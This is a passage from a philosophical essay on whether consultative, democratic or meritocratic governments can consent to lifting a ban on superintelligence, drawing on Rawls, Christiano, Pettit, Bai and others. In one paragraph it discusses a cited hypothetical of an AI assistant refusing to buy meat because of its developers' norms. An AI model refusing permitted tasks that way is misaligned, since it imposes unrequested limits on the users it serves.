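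If Riker is right, other governments would have some reason to trust a decent people's promises about superintelligence, and its consultations might slow a reckless decision. But he admits that a few representatives cannot relay all their members' opinions and will disagree with some, so the government hears a narrower range of views than its people hold. He is also unsure how much influence the non-ruling groups would have over the choice of leaders. These weaknesses do little harm to an argument about peace, which requires only enough restraint to prevent wars, but they matter more if the government is supposed to consent for its people.

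### Whether the idea of a decent people is coherent

All these defences assume that a decent people is possible. Some critics, including Neufeld and Caney, say that Rawls's earlier work rules it out. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and philosophy, and that only oppressive state power could keep them all faithful to one doctrine. He added that a lasting democracy needs its citizens' willing support. Kazanistan also contains lasting religious differences, and its common good idea of justice draws on a religion. By Rawls's reasoning, its rulers would have to oppress people to preserve that idea, and oppressed people do not support their institutions willingly, so the description of Kazanistan would contradict itself.

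*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* offers two replies. The first is that nearly every law restricts some differences between people, so calling a restriction oppressive requires a standard for the proper use of power. Rawls's standard in *Political Liberalism* was the set of basic liberties that a liberal constitution protects. Judging Kazanistan by that standard assumes that every society should be liberal, which is the point in dispute. The second reply is that Rawls was describing the disagreement that develops under free institutions. Members of a decent society would disagree too, but perhaps less deeply, because different institutions had formed them.

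The first reply rebuts the charge of contradiction, but it leaves open whether a particular government uses its power well. The second is a problem for anyone who wants to infer consent from consultation. If the members disagree less because they have had less freedom to hear and develop other views, their agreement is weaker evidence that they accept something.

The same paper argues that liberal peoples would have their own reasons to keep domestic liberties out of international law. Once a right becomes part of an international agreement, each people loses some control over how to interpret and apply it. Similarly, a superintelligence treaty that required every signatory to hold a referendum before lifting a prohibition would set the procedure for France and the United States as well as for Kazanistan, and elected governments might well refuse. But a treaty can leave the procedure to each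 country without declaring that every procedure produces consent.

### From a binding decision to the people's consent

None of these philosophers applies the defence of decent societies to superintelligence. The following argument is an application of their ideas, set out so that each step is open to challenge:

1. The law of a decent people binds its members, so they have a duty to obey decisions that their government reaches through proper consultation.
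2. A people with standing can make treaties and must keep them.
3. Treaties may settle matters of security, including some that put members' lives at stake.
4. If a government has heard all its people's groups, and its decision binds them all, then its acceptance of a risk counts as theirs.
5. So a decent government that consults properly and then signs a treaty lifting a prohibition on superintelligence gives its people's consent.

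The first premise is fairly secure as long as the society is decent. Rawls builds a duty to obey the law into his description of such a society, and Cohen plausibly explains where that duty comes from. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has any such general duty, but their doubts apply to elected governments too and so do not favour democracy over consultation.

The second premise, which comes almost directly from Rawls's eight principles, establishes an obligation between peoples. When a company borrows money, the company owes the debt and its employees have to work with the consequences, but the employees have not individually taken out a loan.

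The third premise is true of many existing treaties. An alliance, for example, can commit a country to a war in which thousands of its citizens will die. But these precedents fit a treaty that prohibits superintelligence better than one that permits it. Rawls's peoples may fight only in self-defence, and a government that conscripts people for that purpose exposes them to one danger to avert another. A prohibition would similarly restrict some people's work to protect everyone, whereas a treaty that lifted it would create a danger. Its supporters could reply that superintelligence might cure diseases or protect the country against a rival, so refusing it would also harm people. That reply may be right, but it needs its own argument, because the fact that governments may send soldiers to war does not establish it.

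The fourth premise is the weak one. A duty to obey is a duty to act or refrain from acting. A conscript may have a duty to report to barracks, but he is not a volunteer. If the law forbids people to sabotage a data centre, a fisherman who opposes superintelligence may have a duty to leave the building alone. But when the government exposes him to the risk of what is inside, it does not require any act of obedience from him. He can comply with every law and still complain that others put him in danger without his agreement, and his duty to obey does not remove that complaint as his consent would.

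The right to emigrate gives some support to the claim that people in a decent society consent to its religious rules, but almost none to the claim that they consent to superintelligence. Rawls requires such a society to let its members emigrate and to help them do so, so a person who could leave but stays has arguably accepted the way his society makes decisions. Emigrants can leave religious rules behind, but they could not escape human extinction, which the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence count among the dangers of superintelligence.

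The best repair is to point out that we say a country has accepted a risk when its elected government joins an alliance, keeps nuclear weapons or licenses a dangerous industry, even though few citizens ever gave permission for that particular risk. Some voted against the government, and others were children or had no vote. If that is a reasonable way to talk, a people's consent cannot consist of permission from each member and must come from something about the process. The defender of consultation can propose that it comes from giving everyone's interests and objections due consideration, which a decent society does. Cohen's account of membership lends this some support. He holds that a society treats a person as a member when it duly considers her good, both in reaching decisions and in their content.

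This repair shows that a democrat cannot dismiss consultation merely because some members of a decent society never agreed. But it does not prove that due consideration is what makes an elected government's decision count as the people's. A democrat will say that the decision counts as theirs because they have equal votes and the power to remove the government. Cohen gives this reply some support, since he thinks democratic institutions express a respect for members as equals that membership alone does not require. The repair also does not prove that elected governments have any authority to consent to a risk of this size. If they do not, the comparison shows only that neither kind of government has it.

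### Forty groups in Kazanistan

A hypothetical case shows how much the argument asks of consultation. Suppose Kazanistan has ten million adult members in 40 groups, and its rulers want to join a treaty that lifts an international prohibition on superintelligence. They consult all the groups. Fifteen support the treaty and 25 object. Of the 25, twelve fear that nobody will be able to control the systems, eight fear for their livelihoods and five object on religious grounds. Rawls's six guidelines would then require the following:

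1. The rulers must have put the question to all 40 groups before deciding. If they skipped two that they expected to be difficult, the consultation fails, whatever the other 38 said.
2. Every one of the ten million must belong to one of the 40 groups. Migrant workers whom the country has admitted as members, for example, cannot fall between the farmers' body and the builders'.
3. Each body must include people from the group it represents who share its fundamental interests. A fishermen's body made up entirely of ministry officials would not count.
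4. The rulers must weigh all 25 objections, and officials must justify the decision if called upon. They cannot answer the twelve groups worried about control with a promise of new jobs.
5. The decision should follow Kazanistan's special priorities. Since one of these is to respect the religious minorities, the rulers would have to consider what the treaty would do to them and could not appeal only to national prestige.
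6. The decision must fit into a fair scheme of cooperation with explicit terms. The eight groups that fear for their livelihoods could reasonably ask who would receive the gains from superintelligence and what their own members would get.

Suppose the government replies to all 25, and ten are satisfied. The other fifteen explain why they are not, and the government owes them a fuller reply. Once it has given one, the rulers may sign, even if the fifteen still object. They could also have signed if none of the 25 had been satisfied, provided they had sincerely weighed the objections and answered them. Rawls does not say how many rounds there must be, or whether the rulers have to finish replying before they act. A good reply would be worth very little if it came after a decision that might be impossible to reverse.

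The dissenters might still argue to the judges, who supported reform of women's rights in Rawls's story, that the treaty does not fit the society's common good idea of justice. But they would need to persuade the judges, no matter how many groups objected.

The number of objecting groups is also a weaker guide to what the people think than it may seem. Suppose the 25 objecting groups have 100,000 members each, while the 15 supporting groups have 500,000 each. Three-quarters of the people then belong to groups that support the treaty. Suppose also that 40% of the members of the supporting groups privately oppose it, as do 80% of the members of the objecting groups. The treaty then has three million opponents in the supporting groups and two million in the objecting groups, which together make up half the population. The rulers would hear 25 objections but couldn't tell from the consultation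 alone whether most of the people agreed with them.

Cohen's stricter wording might rule out some of this. He wants decisions to result from a process that represents everyone's interests and opinions, and one could doubt that a decision opposed by 25 of 40 groups meets that standard. But he also lets a society give some groups special weight, and he doesn't say how much opposition should stop the rulers from proceeding.

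A defender could say that the people acted through its own constitution when the rulers signed, just as a democracy acts through a parliament that overrides a large minority. But in a parliament of 40 members with equal votes, 25 votes against would have defeated the treaty. Kazanistan could adopt a similar rule that bars the rulers from lifting the prohibition while more than half of the groups object. This would give the groups a vote and modify Rawls's fourth guideline, which leaves the final decision to the rulers, though he allows that decent peoples may be organized in other ways.

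## The case that only democratic authorization counts

Kazanistan's rulers could sign the treaty over the objections of 25 of its 40 groups because its members can neither vote on the treaty nor dismiss the rulers afterwards. Anyone who thinks that only democratic authorization counts would conclude that these rulers cannot consent for their people. The philosophers who argue for this view were writing about justice, human rights and international institutions, so applying their arguments to superintelligence again extends them beyond their original subjects. The arguments also differ enough that a reader may accept one and reject the rest.

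### An equal say

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives the most developed argument from equality, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), and later papers. He starts from the claim that everyone's interests matter equally. People who share a society have conflicting interests, disagree about how to organize it and make mistakes, and their mistakes tend to favour people like themselves. A ruler who sincerely tried to advance everyone's interests equally would have to rely on his own view of what those interests were. Members who disagreed with him could not see that he was treating them as equals. Christiano concludes that "the only public way of realizing the equality of persons" is to give each of them an equal say, in a passage quoted by Peter (2015), in *A human right to democracy?*

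The argument applies to superintelligence. Suppose a ministry in Kazanistan decides that national prestige outweighs the fishermen's fear for their livelihoods. The fishermen cannot easily tell from its polite reply whether it weighed that fear carefully or decided on other grounds. With equal votes, they would at least know that they had counted as much as everyone else.

Peter accepts most of Christiano's picture of politics but doubts that it justifies giving everyone an equal say. She argues that people may want someone to correct the biases of the powerful without needing to do it themselves. They may want their society to fit their judgement of how it should be without particularly wanting to express that judgement. They may also care more about other kinds of recognition than about a vote. If so, a procedure without elections could serve the same interests, perhaps better. For example,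 an independent safety board might do more than a popular vote to correct a ministry's optimism about superintelligence.

This is the best reply to Christiano, but it answers only part of his case. A board can correct a bias on a fisherman's behalf, but it is harder to see how a government can recognize him as an equal while giving his judgement less weight than his neighbour's because of his religion.

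Peter herself rejects the argument that justice gives everyone a human right to democracy. She defends a weaker right to political participation, which she interprets as a right to be heard in public reasoning. She draws on the legal scholar Henry Steiner, who found two parts to this right in human rights treaties. The first is a right to take part in public affairs, which is too vague to require any particular system. The second concerns elections, and Peter thinks systems quite unlike Western democracies could satisfy it. A decent consultation hierarchy would probably satisfy the first part, and perhaps the second if its groups chose their own representatives.

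She still thinks democracy is valuable, especially when nobody is in a privileged position to say what the right decision is. She sees less room for it when somebody can establish the answer. Superintelligence seems to involve both kinds of question. Whether engineers can control a system is a question of fact, and a vote would be a poor way to answer it. But engineers have no special authority on how much danger to accept for the chance of curing diseases.

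### Living by someone else's leave

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues from freedom instead. In *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices and she has no control over how he uses that power. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if he never whips her, because he could do so whenever he chose. Every government interferes with people, and Pettit thinks it avoids dominating them only if they share equally in controlling what it does. He thinks they need elections for that, as well as ways to contest decisions between elections.

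Kazanistan's rulers are somewhat more constrained than the master, because the law obliges them to consult every group and answer objections, and the judges may side with a dissenter. This arguably gives members some control. Elections leave a permanent minority with little power over the majority that keeps outvoting it, which is one reason Pettit wants channels for contesting decisions. An elected government without such channels might dominate a religious minority more than Kazanistan does. But Kazanistan's members still have little control over their rulers, because they can enforce the rulers' duties only by persuading officials they cannot remove.

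Cohen's standard of collective self-determination requires representation, dissent and public reasons but not equal votes. *Is There a Human Right to Democracy? A Response to Joshua Cohen* (Gilabert 2012) opens with a protester in Cairo's Tahrir Square who told the ruling generals that the people were the rulers and the army should follow their orders. Gilabert thinks it is insulting for a government to say its decisions belong equally to everyone while giving some members a smaller part in making them. He also questions Cohen's example of a society where democratic ideas have little hold. He asks how anyone can know what its people consider just if they have never organized freely or held political responsibility.

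Lever (2017), in *Towards a Political Philosophy of Human Rights*, answers this last point well. She says people should know about the alternatives and be free to discuss them, but it does not follow that they must do so in a democracy. Democracies have their own failures of deliberation, and some people who understand the alternatives may still feel themselves full members of a society with a hereditary monarch. Cohen's rights of expression and dissent would let an observer find out whether they do, though a few official meetings would not be enough.

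Gilabert adds in a footnote that a collective's self-determination may not fully represent an individual's unless she is as free as everyone else to shape the collective's decisions. He presents this as a worry and does not develop it, but of Cohen's critics discussed here, he comes closest to saying that consultation cannot produce a member's consent. He says his paper shows that Cohen has not ruled out a human right to democracy, but does not establish that there is one.

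In *Is There a Human Right to Democracy? Beyond Interventionism and Indifference* (2011), the political theorist Seyla Benhabib challenges Cohen to explain how a right to dissent could survive without permanent representative bodies independent of the regime. She notes that he offers no example of a society where it does, not even an imaginary one like Kazanistan. In her view, his idea of membership leads either to benevolent despotism or, if he takes it seriously, to self-government.

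Cohen could reply that his first condition already requires representation, and that representatives can be independent without everyone having an equal vote. The British Parliament restrained governments long before most British adults could vote. So Benhabib gives a strong reason to want robust institutions, but a weaker one to insist on equality within them.

Her starting point is more useful on the question of consent. She bases human rights on what she calls communicative freedom, the capacity to say yes or no to a claim for reasons one understands, and she thinks people must be authors of their laws as well as subject to them. A medical comparison, which is not hers, shows what this means for consultation. If a patient says no and the surgeon operates anyway, he has not obtained her consent, however carefully he explained himself first.

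Christiano's view allows a people to authorize a government without elections. He thinks people can waive the right to democracy, because giving it up can itself be a way of controlling their political world. On Lever's account of his view, the consent would have to be universal. A people that unanimously chose a consultation hierarchy would then have exercised its right rather than been denied it. But large societies do not agree unanimously on anything so contentious. Even if one did, waiving votes on taxes and fisheries would probably not cover a decision that might kill everyone, including children born after the waiver.

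### Tolerating abroad what liberals reject at home

Another group of critics thinks that Rawls contradicts himself. In *Political Liberalism*, he wanted a liberal state to tolerate many religious and philosophical doctrines, provided that their followers respected everyone's basic liberties. A church may reserve its priesthood for men, but it may not use the law to reserve the cabinet for its own members. Yet in *The Law of Peoples*, he asks liberal governments to accept as an equal a country that reserves its highest offices for Muslims. Kok-Chor Tan, in *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000), argues that Rawls extends toleration too far. Liberals tolerate different ideas of a good life but not illiberal politics at home, and Tan sees no good reason for them to tolerate illiberal politics abroad.

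Another version of the objection, in Fernando Tesón's *The Rawlsian Theory of International Law* (1995), is that Rawls's earlier essay conceded too much to illiberal governments, whose moral standing ought to depend on how they treat individuals. Andrew Kuper, in *Rawlsian Global Justice* (2000), instead faults the original position because nobody in it represents dissenters within a people. If the representatives acted for individuals instead of peoples, and did not know which country each individual would live in, they would be unlikely to accept a world in which some individuals had fewer political rights.

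Simon Caney and Blain Neufeld also focus on individuals and doubt that the idea of a decent people is coherent. In *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005), Caney argues that the usual reasons for giving people civil and political rights do not depend on their nationality. If a Frenchwoman should not be kept out of office because of her religion, neither should a citizen of Kazanistan. Neufeld's *Civic Respect, Political Liberalism, and Non-Liberal Societies* (2005) appeals to the respect that citizens owe one another as free and equal. He thinks that political liberals cannot consistently be committed to this respect and also fully accept, as Rawls does, societies that withhold it.

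Benhabib objects, partly on historical grounds, that Rawls and Cohen treat whole peoples as though each had one settled outlook. She points out that about 99% of Turks are Muslim, yet arguments about rights, equality and representation have been part of reform in Turkey since the early nineteenth century. In 2007 and 2008, Buddhist monks in Myanmar and Tibet were risking torture and death for human rights and democracy while philosophers were arguing that democracy was not a human right. In her view, liberals who overlook such people out of respect for their culture are indifferent to them.

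Rawls's defenders can best answer the charge of inconsistency by separating two questions. *Political Liberalism* is about what a state may do to its own citizens with laws they cannot escape, while *The Law of Peoples* is about how one people should treat another. Rawls makes the comparison with churches and universities to show this difference. Kazanistan's own rulers, not the liberal governments that trade with it on equal terms, shut its Christians out of office.

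The reply removes the formal contradiction but does less to answer Kuper, who could say that Rawls has just assumed that peoples are the right parties to the agreement. It also works only if the Christians are no worse off when the liberal government treats their rulers as equals. A treaty on superintelligence might not meet that condition. If France lifted a prohibition and defended the risk to Kazanistan's Christians by pointing to their rulers' signature, it would be helping to endanger them based on consent in which they had no equal say.

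### Whether democracies protect people better

Christiano also defends democracy by its results, in *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy* (2011). He relies on comparative research finding that democracies with broadly equal votes and real competition between parties torture, kill and arbitrarily imprison their own people much less often than other states do. He argues that this record is good enough, and the record of other systems bad enough, to make democracy a human right.

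In *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004), Christian Davenport and David Armstrong analyzed data from 1976 to 1996 and found that small steps towards democracy made no visible difference to repression. More democracy went with less abuse only above a fairly high threshold. This weakens the hope that some consultation will bring some of the benefits of democracy. But most of the states below the threshold were nothing like Kazanistan, so the finding provides little direct evidence about a society that met all of Rawls's requirements.

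Gilabert expects this pattern because rulers neglect people who cannot affect their hold on power, as they neglected women and workers without property before those groups could vote. He admits that an enlightened elite could look after everyone, but he thinks it irresponsible to count on one.

The strongest objection extends Cohen's point about famines. Democracies usually have independent courts, a free press and constitutional limits as well as elections, so Peter asks whether their better record is due to democracy or to the rule of law. Lever thinks philosophers have hardly begun to separate the two, and suggests studying countries that had constitutional government before universal suffrage. Britain did not give the vote to all men over 21 and to women over 30 until 1918, or to women on equal terms until 1928. Switzerland kept women out of national elections until 1971. Lever regards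 Switzerland as one of the few examples of a decent but hierarchical society that became a democracy peacefully, and many people who lived through the change could still tell researchers what difference it made.

One study that Lever mentions gives some support to the democrats. The economist Grant Miller (2008) used the fact that American states gave women the vote at different times. He found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15% afterwards, as politicians responded by spending more on public health. Each state's constitution otherwise stayed much the same, so the votes themselves seem to have mattered.

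Gilabert thinks democracy belongs on the list of rights, along with the rule of law and a free press, because it makes abuses significantly less likely. He does not claim that abuses happen only where there is no democracy, but he thinks keeping it on the list is prudent under uncertainty, which is a sensible position for someone designing a constitution.

This evidence is harder to apply to superintelligence. Researchers can compare governments' records on torture and clean water because governments have made those decisions many times, but no government has yet lived with the results of permitting superintelligence. Elections discipline rulers partly because voters can punish them for bad results. An elected president who fears losing office may be more careful about a risky dam. But if the risk is human extinction, there may be no voters left to punish her, so the next election gives her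 no more reason to be careful than a monarch has. Democracies' record is still a reason to trust them more in general, but less of it applies here than Christiano's argument needs.

### When one state's consent should count for others

Under the law of treaties, how a government came to power has almost no bearing on whether it can bind its state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides that every state can make treaties, and that its head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for it without showing special authorization. A state may not disown a treaty because its representative exceeded their powers under domestic law, unless the breach was obvious and the rule was fundamentally important. A treaty is void if another state imposed it by unlawful force, but not because the government that signed it never won an election.

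Whether a government can bind its country depends mainly on whether it is in control. In the Tinoco arbitration of 1923, Britain made claims against Costa Rica that arose from dealings with Federico Tinoco, who had seized power there in 1917. Costa Rica replied that his government had been unlawful and that Britain had never recognized it. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco could bind the country because he had actually governed it, although Britain's claims failed for other reasons. By this standard, the Chinese government's consent to a superintelligence treaty would bind China as firmly as the US government's consent would bind the United States, once each had completed its own procedures.

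Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, accept that international institutions need a standard of legitimacy less demanding than full justice. But they deny that the consent of states, whatever their form of government, can provide it. Their examples include the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the climate regime built around the Kyoto Protocol. An agency that enforced a ban on superintelligence, or decided when to lift it, would be the same kind of institution.

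Buchanan and Keohane's main objection is that many states "are non-democratic and systematically violate the human rights of their citizens". These states are illegitimate, so their consent cannot give an institution legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane also consider the practical defence that requiring every state's consent protects weak states from strong ones. They answer that this requirement would give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states have more to fear from what powerful states do outside institutions than inside them.

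They find the consent of democratic states much more plausible, if those states also respect their citizens' rights. They strongly presume that an institution is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of such states, which might have to reaffirm a treaty periodically, for example. Not every democracy has to agree, because some prefer isolation and others may be doing what the institution exists to stop. A body set up to prevent unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one opposed it.

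Democratic consent is not sufficient either. A weak democracy has little practical choice but to join the WTO, so its membership is not fully voluntary. The chain of delegation from voters to the international officials who make rules is so long that voters have almost no real influence. Democracies may also ignore foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add other requirements, including respect for basic human rights and openness to outside criticism.

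Their case against non-democratic consent does not cover Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined decent people. They say that states which lack democracy and abuse human rights have no legitimacy to transfer, but a decent people lacks democracy without abusing human rights in that way. Their positive standard still gives weight only to democracies, so it excludes a decent people's consent without an argument that this consent is worthless. To make that argument, they would need reasons like Christiano's or Pettit's.

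Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, argues that they have not shown even democratic consent to be necessary. They had said that accepting any state's consent would free states from the most minimal moral requirements. He replies that requiring every state's consent would demand a good deal of states, since each would have to refuse to recognize an institution that ignored the others. He also thinks they treat inequality of power as an anomaly, although powerful states shape international institutions from the start. His reply shows that the older rule had a moral purpose, to make states respect one another, but it does not explain how a tyrant's consent could express the will of the people he rules.

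Consent may also not be needed at all. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) holds that international law can have some legitimacy because of what it helps its subjects do, even if it is neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement. A ban on superintelligence might be defensible on this ground if it reliably prevented a catastrophe, whoever had signed it. The argument supports a ban more than it supports lifting one, because if the only justification offered for lifting the ban is that the public agreed, good results cannot replace that agreement.

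Buchanan and Keohane's proposed standard would also have an awkward result for superintelligence, as their own remark about foreigners suggests. If only democracies' consent counted, American and European voters could meet the standard while China's people had no say. That would not be democratic authorization by everyone who faced the risk.

### Approving a technology and choosing its values

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of some new technologies as experiments on society, because people learn about many of the risks only once the technology is in use. Doctors who run an experiment need each subject's informed consent, but requiring this for a technology that affects a whole population would let any one person stop it. Van de Poel instead proposes 16 conditions, one of which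 is that democratically legitimized bodies approve the experiment.

He does not treat that approval as sufficient for consent. Other conditions on his list require that the people affected be informed, able to influence the experiment and able to withdraw from it. Those in charge should also contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, and be able and willing to stop. If the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence are right about the dangers, nobody could withdraw from the effects of superintelligence and perhaps nobody could stop it. A parliament's approval would then meet one condition, but some of the most important ones would remain unmet.

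In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask who should choose the norms that an AI system follows, a narrower question than whether anyone should build it. One answer is to rely on moral experts or theories, and another is to give everyone affected a say. People disagree so deeply about values that nobody can justify imposing a set of norms just by proving it correct. Supporters of the democratic answer hope that a fair political process can provide the missing justification.

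Some who hold that only democratic authorization counts expect it to produce better results. They may appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, if they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. With three voters who each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single voter. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and that a panel of experts could also appeal to it.

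They take more interest in the argument from coercion. Suppose that an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers gave it norms that forbid this. To show that such cases call for democratic control, a defender has to establish four claims:

1. Developers can coerce users through an AI system's norms.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Leaving the choice to experts could not prevent it.

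Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all of these. The shopper is not coerced if she can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher, so regulators could prevent coercion by keeping several differently designed systems available. Experts might also justify their choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. And some of the people affected might reasonably reject a democratic process's own rules about who votes and how. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly.

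Their first difficulty largely disappears if one applies the argument to the decision to build superintelligence, since nobody could avoid the risk of extinction by choosing a different product. The problem of justifying the rules remains, and is probably worse, because the decision also affects foreigners and future generations, and no existing electorate includes them all.

### Unjust consultation and missing consent

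Whether a procedure is fair is a separate question from whether it produces consent. A climbing club that never lets women lead an expedition treats them unfairly, but a woman who freely signs up for a dangerous climb has still accepted the danger. A lottery for jury service gives everyone the same chance of being picked, but the people who receive a summons have not volunteered.

If Christiano's argument from equality succeeds, it shows that consultation is unjust. Showing that consultation cannot produce consent also requires Gilabert's suggestion that a decision is not fully mine unless I had as much say in it as anyone else. That is too strong as a general rule. If I give my sister medical power of attorney, her decision can count as mine even if I have no say in it. But members of a decent people have usually not authorized anyone in this way, and being born into a fishermen's association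 is no substitute for doing so.

The charge of inconsistency gives liberal governments a reason not to rely on Kazanistan's signature when they expose its people to danger, but it does not show whether the signature counts as the people's consent. Christiano's evidence about results has even less to do with consent, because a government can have a good record without its people's permission. Buchanan and Keohane do address whether consent is valid, but they have to rely on someone else's reasoning when a state respects its people's rights.

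Pettit and Benhabib offer the most promising argument, because consent requires the power to refuse, which consulted groups lack. In a democracy, a majority of citizens could refuse the treaty by voting it down or by removing the government before it signed. Outvoted citizens could not stop the decision, as defenders of consultation will point out, so an election does not produce the consent of each citizen. But in Kazanistan, the rulers could sign even if all 40 groups objected. If the rulers needed the agreement of most of the groups, Pettit and Benhabib's argument would lose much of its force, even though the groups' votes might remain very unequal.

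## The case that competent government is enough

Pettit and Benhabib ask whether people can refuse what their rulers propose. Defenders of political meritocracy care more about how well the rulers govern. They want people selected for ability and virtue to rule, either instead of elected representatives or alongside them. They think a government has authority because it serves its people well, and that votes and consultations are valuable mainly because they help it do so. Rawls disagrees, since he requires a decent people's rulers to hear every group even if the rulers would have decided just as well without doing so.

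Daniel Bell, Tongdong Bai and Joseph Chan are the most important writers here. All three draw on Confucius and his follower Mencius, and none defends unlimited rule by experts.

### Bell's three levels and Bai's two chambers

Bell defends his model in *The China Model* (2015). He summarized it in a New York discussion, published by ChinaFile, as democracy at the bottom, experiments in the middle and meritocracy at the top. Village issues are fairly simple, and villagers know the candidates' characters. National issues are more complex and mistakes do more harm, so Bell thinks a large country should select leaders of superior ability and virtue. Imperial China did this for long periods by examining candidates and then judging their performance in lower posts. Bell believes the same ideal has guided recent Chinese reforms, though he stresses that practice falls far short of it. He also wants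 freer village elections, public hearings and referendums.

Bai (2020), in *Against Political Equality*, keeps elections at the national level but does not let them settle everything. He thinks that "one person, one vote" encourages suspicion of able leaders, neglects people who cannot vote, lets majorities override minorities and depends on voters who often misjudge their own interests. He would leave small communities fully democratic. At every higher level, he would pair an elected lower house, which expresses whether people are satisfied with their government, with an upper house whose members have the knowledge and character to judge policy. He suggests three ways to fill the upper house, which a country could combine:

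- Legislators at one level choose the upper house of the next level from among themselves.
- Candidates pass examinations, study at an academy and serve in local office before a final selection.
- The law reserves seats for people with a record of service, such as scientists, retired officers, or a governor who has served two terms with at least 40% approval and no grave misconduct.

Members might serve a single term of six or eight years so they would not worry about re-election. Bai also insists on the rule of law, human rights and free speech.

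Bell would give the upper house more weight on long-term questions and on those that affect people without votes, but he does not say how much. The weights could decide whether a treaty on superintelligence passes. Suppose 35% of the lower house and 60% of the upper house support a treaty that would lift a prohibition. If the houses count equally, average support is 47.5% and the treaty fails. If the upper house counts double, support rises to almost 52% and the treaty passes, although nearly two-thirds of the people's representatives voted against it. Bell's earlier plan, from 2006, would have let a supermajority of an upper house chosen by examination override the elected house. If the required supermajority were two-thirds, 60% would not be enough.

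### Authority as a service

Chan's *Confucian Perfectionism* (2013) gives a fuller account of why good service should confer authority. He argues that for the early Confucians, a ruler's office has value only because it protects people and improves their lives. Nobody, including the people, owns political authority or has a natural right to it. Citizens who vote take a share of power over one another, so Chan thinks their share needs the same justification as a king's. This is a fair challenge to democrats who assume that only unelected rulers have to justify themselves. His standard is fairly forgiving, since a ruler only has to be good enough and the people need not replace him whenever someone better comes along.

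Chan borrows the term "service conception" from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose own test is more precise. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons she already has by following his directives than by relying on her own judgement. Fishermen, for example, all have reason to preserve the fish stock, but none knows how much the others are catching. If a ministry sets quotas using good data, each fisherman will do better by keeping to his quota than by guessing. The quota therefore binds him, and he should follow it instead of working out for himself how much to catch.

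By this test, a government can have authority over some people and not others. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to a government's authority on drug safety. An AI engineer who understood a system better than the ministry did might be in a similar position. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. A wise aunt has no authority to choose her nephew's wife, even if she would choose better than he would.

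Raz's test supports a ban on superintelligence quite well, though he was not writing about it. Engineers already have a reason not to endanger everyone, but each may fear that if she stops, a rival will carry on. If they all obey a ban, they can all act on that reason.

### Why selected rulers might handle superintelligence better

Bai touches on AI in his postscript, where he lists it with the atomic bomb and new viruses as a technology that may threaten human survival. He wants able people to have more say over such technologies alongside the public. He admits that concrete proposals about what they should decide are "still wanting", but his general arguments suggest three reasons to prefer selected rulers on this subject.

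The subject is technically difficult, and Bai follows the political scientist Russell Hardin, who argued that citizens have little reason to inform themselves when a single vote almost never changes the result. If a teacher needed 200 hours to form a sensible view on whether anyone could control superintelligence, she would spend five working weeks on one vote among millions. A member of Bai's upper house would study the question as part of her job, and her vote might well matter.

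The consequences may also take a long time to appear. An elected president who keeps a prohibition in place may give up economic growth before the next election, while the disaster she prevents might have happened decades later. A legislator serving a single eight-year term has less to lose by being patient.

Finally, no electorate includes everyone at risk. Even a referendum in every country would leave out children and future generations. Somebody has to judge on their behalf, and Bai would give that job mainly to the upper house.

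The first reason is weaker than it looks, because elected governments already employ experts. Alan Patten, in *Democracy or Hierarchy?*, points out that a democracy can have a professional civil service that answers to elected representatives. A parliament could set up a safety agency, listen to it and still make the final decision. The third reason is better, because the democratic case for an equal say does little for people who are not yet born. But future people cannot remove a selected legislator either, so their protection would depend on her conscience. Patten also doubts that American climate policy, one of Bai's main examples, shows democratic short-sightedness. He suggests that undemocratic parts of the American system, such as the Senate and the political influence of the rich, may be more to blame.

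### Patten's objections and Bai's replies

Patten's main criticism is that "serving the people" can mean two things. It can mean advancing the interests people have outside politics, such as health and income, or advancing all their legitimate interests, which could include an interest in how decisions are made. The first meaning favours meritocracy but leaves that interest out. If Bai intends the second, he has to show that better results outweigh people's interest in having a say, and Patten thinks he has not tried to. A fisherman who would be equally safe under either system might still object that other people had chosen the danger for him.

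In *A Moderate, A-metaphysical, and Hierarchical Proposal to Save Liberal Orders*, Bai (2022) concedes that nobody can defend his version of meritocracy if self-government through equal votes is a fundamental value, but he does not think it is one. He also argues that the prestige of able rulers teaches everyone else that people must earn a part in politics, though he admits that this too is a claim about good consequences. So the argument from results cannot persuade someone who values an equal say for its own sake.

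Patten also asks which results count as good. Bai sometimes mentions economic growth, but a political system has to decide how much growth matters compared with other goals. It also has to decide how much risk to accept from superintelligence, and a defender of meritocracy cannot show that selected rulers would decide this well without first assuming an answer.

A third complaint is that Bai compares real democracies with an ideal meritocracy. Patten expects that whoever selects the elite will soon reward loyalty, and that successful people will struggle to see things as poorer people do. Bai replies in the 2022 article that he is comparing ideals, and that he uses real democracies only to illustrate faults inherent in "one person, one vote". This answers part of the complaint, but one of his premises is that people tend to fall back on their own interests. If this is true of people in general,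 it must also be true of the members of his upper house. For example, a legislator who has spent her career promoting a national AI programme may find it hard to admit that the programme is dangerous.

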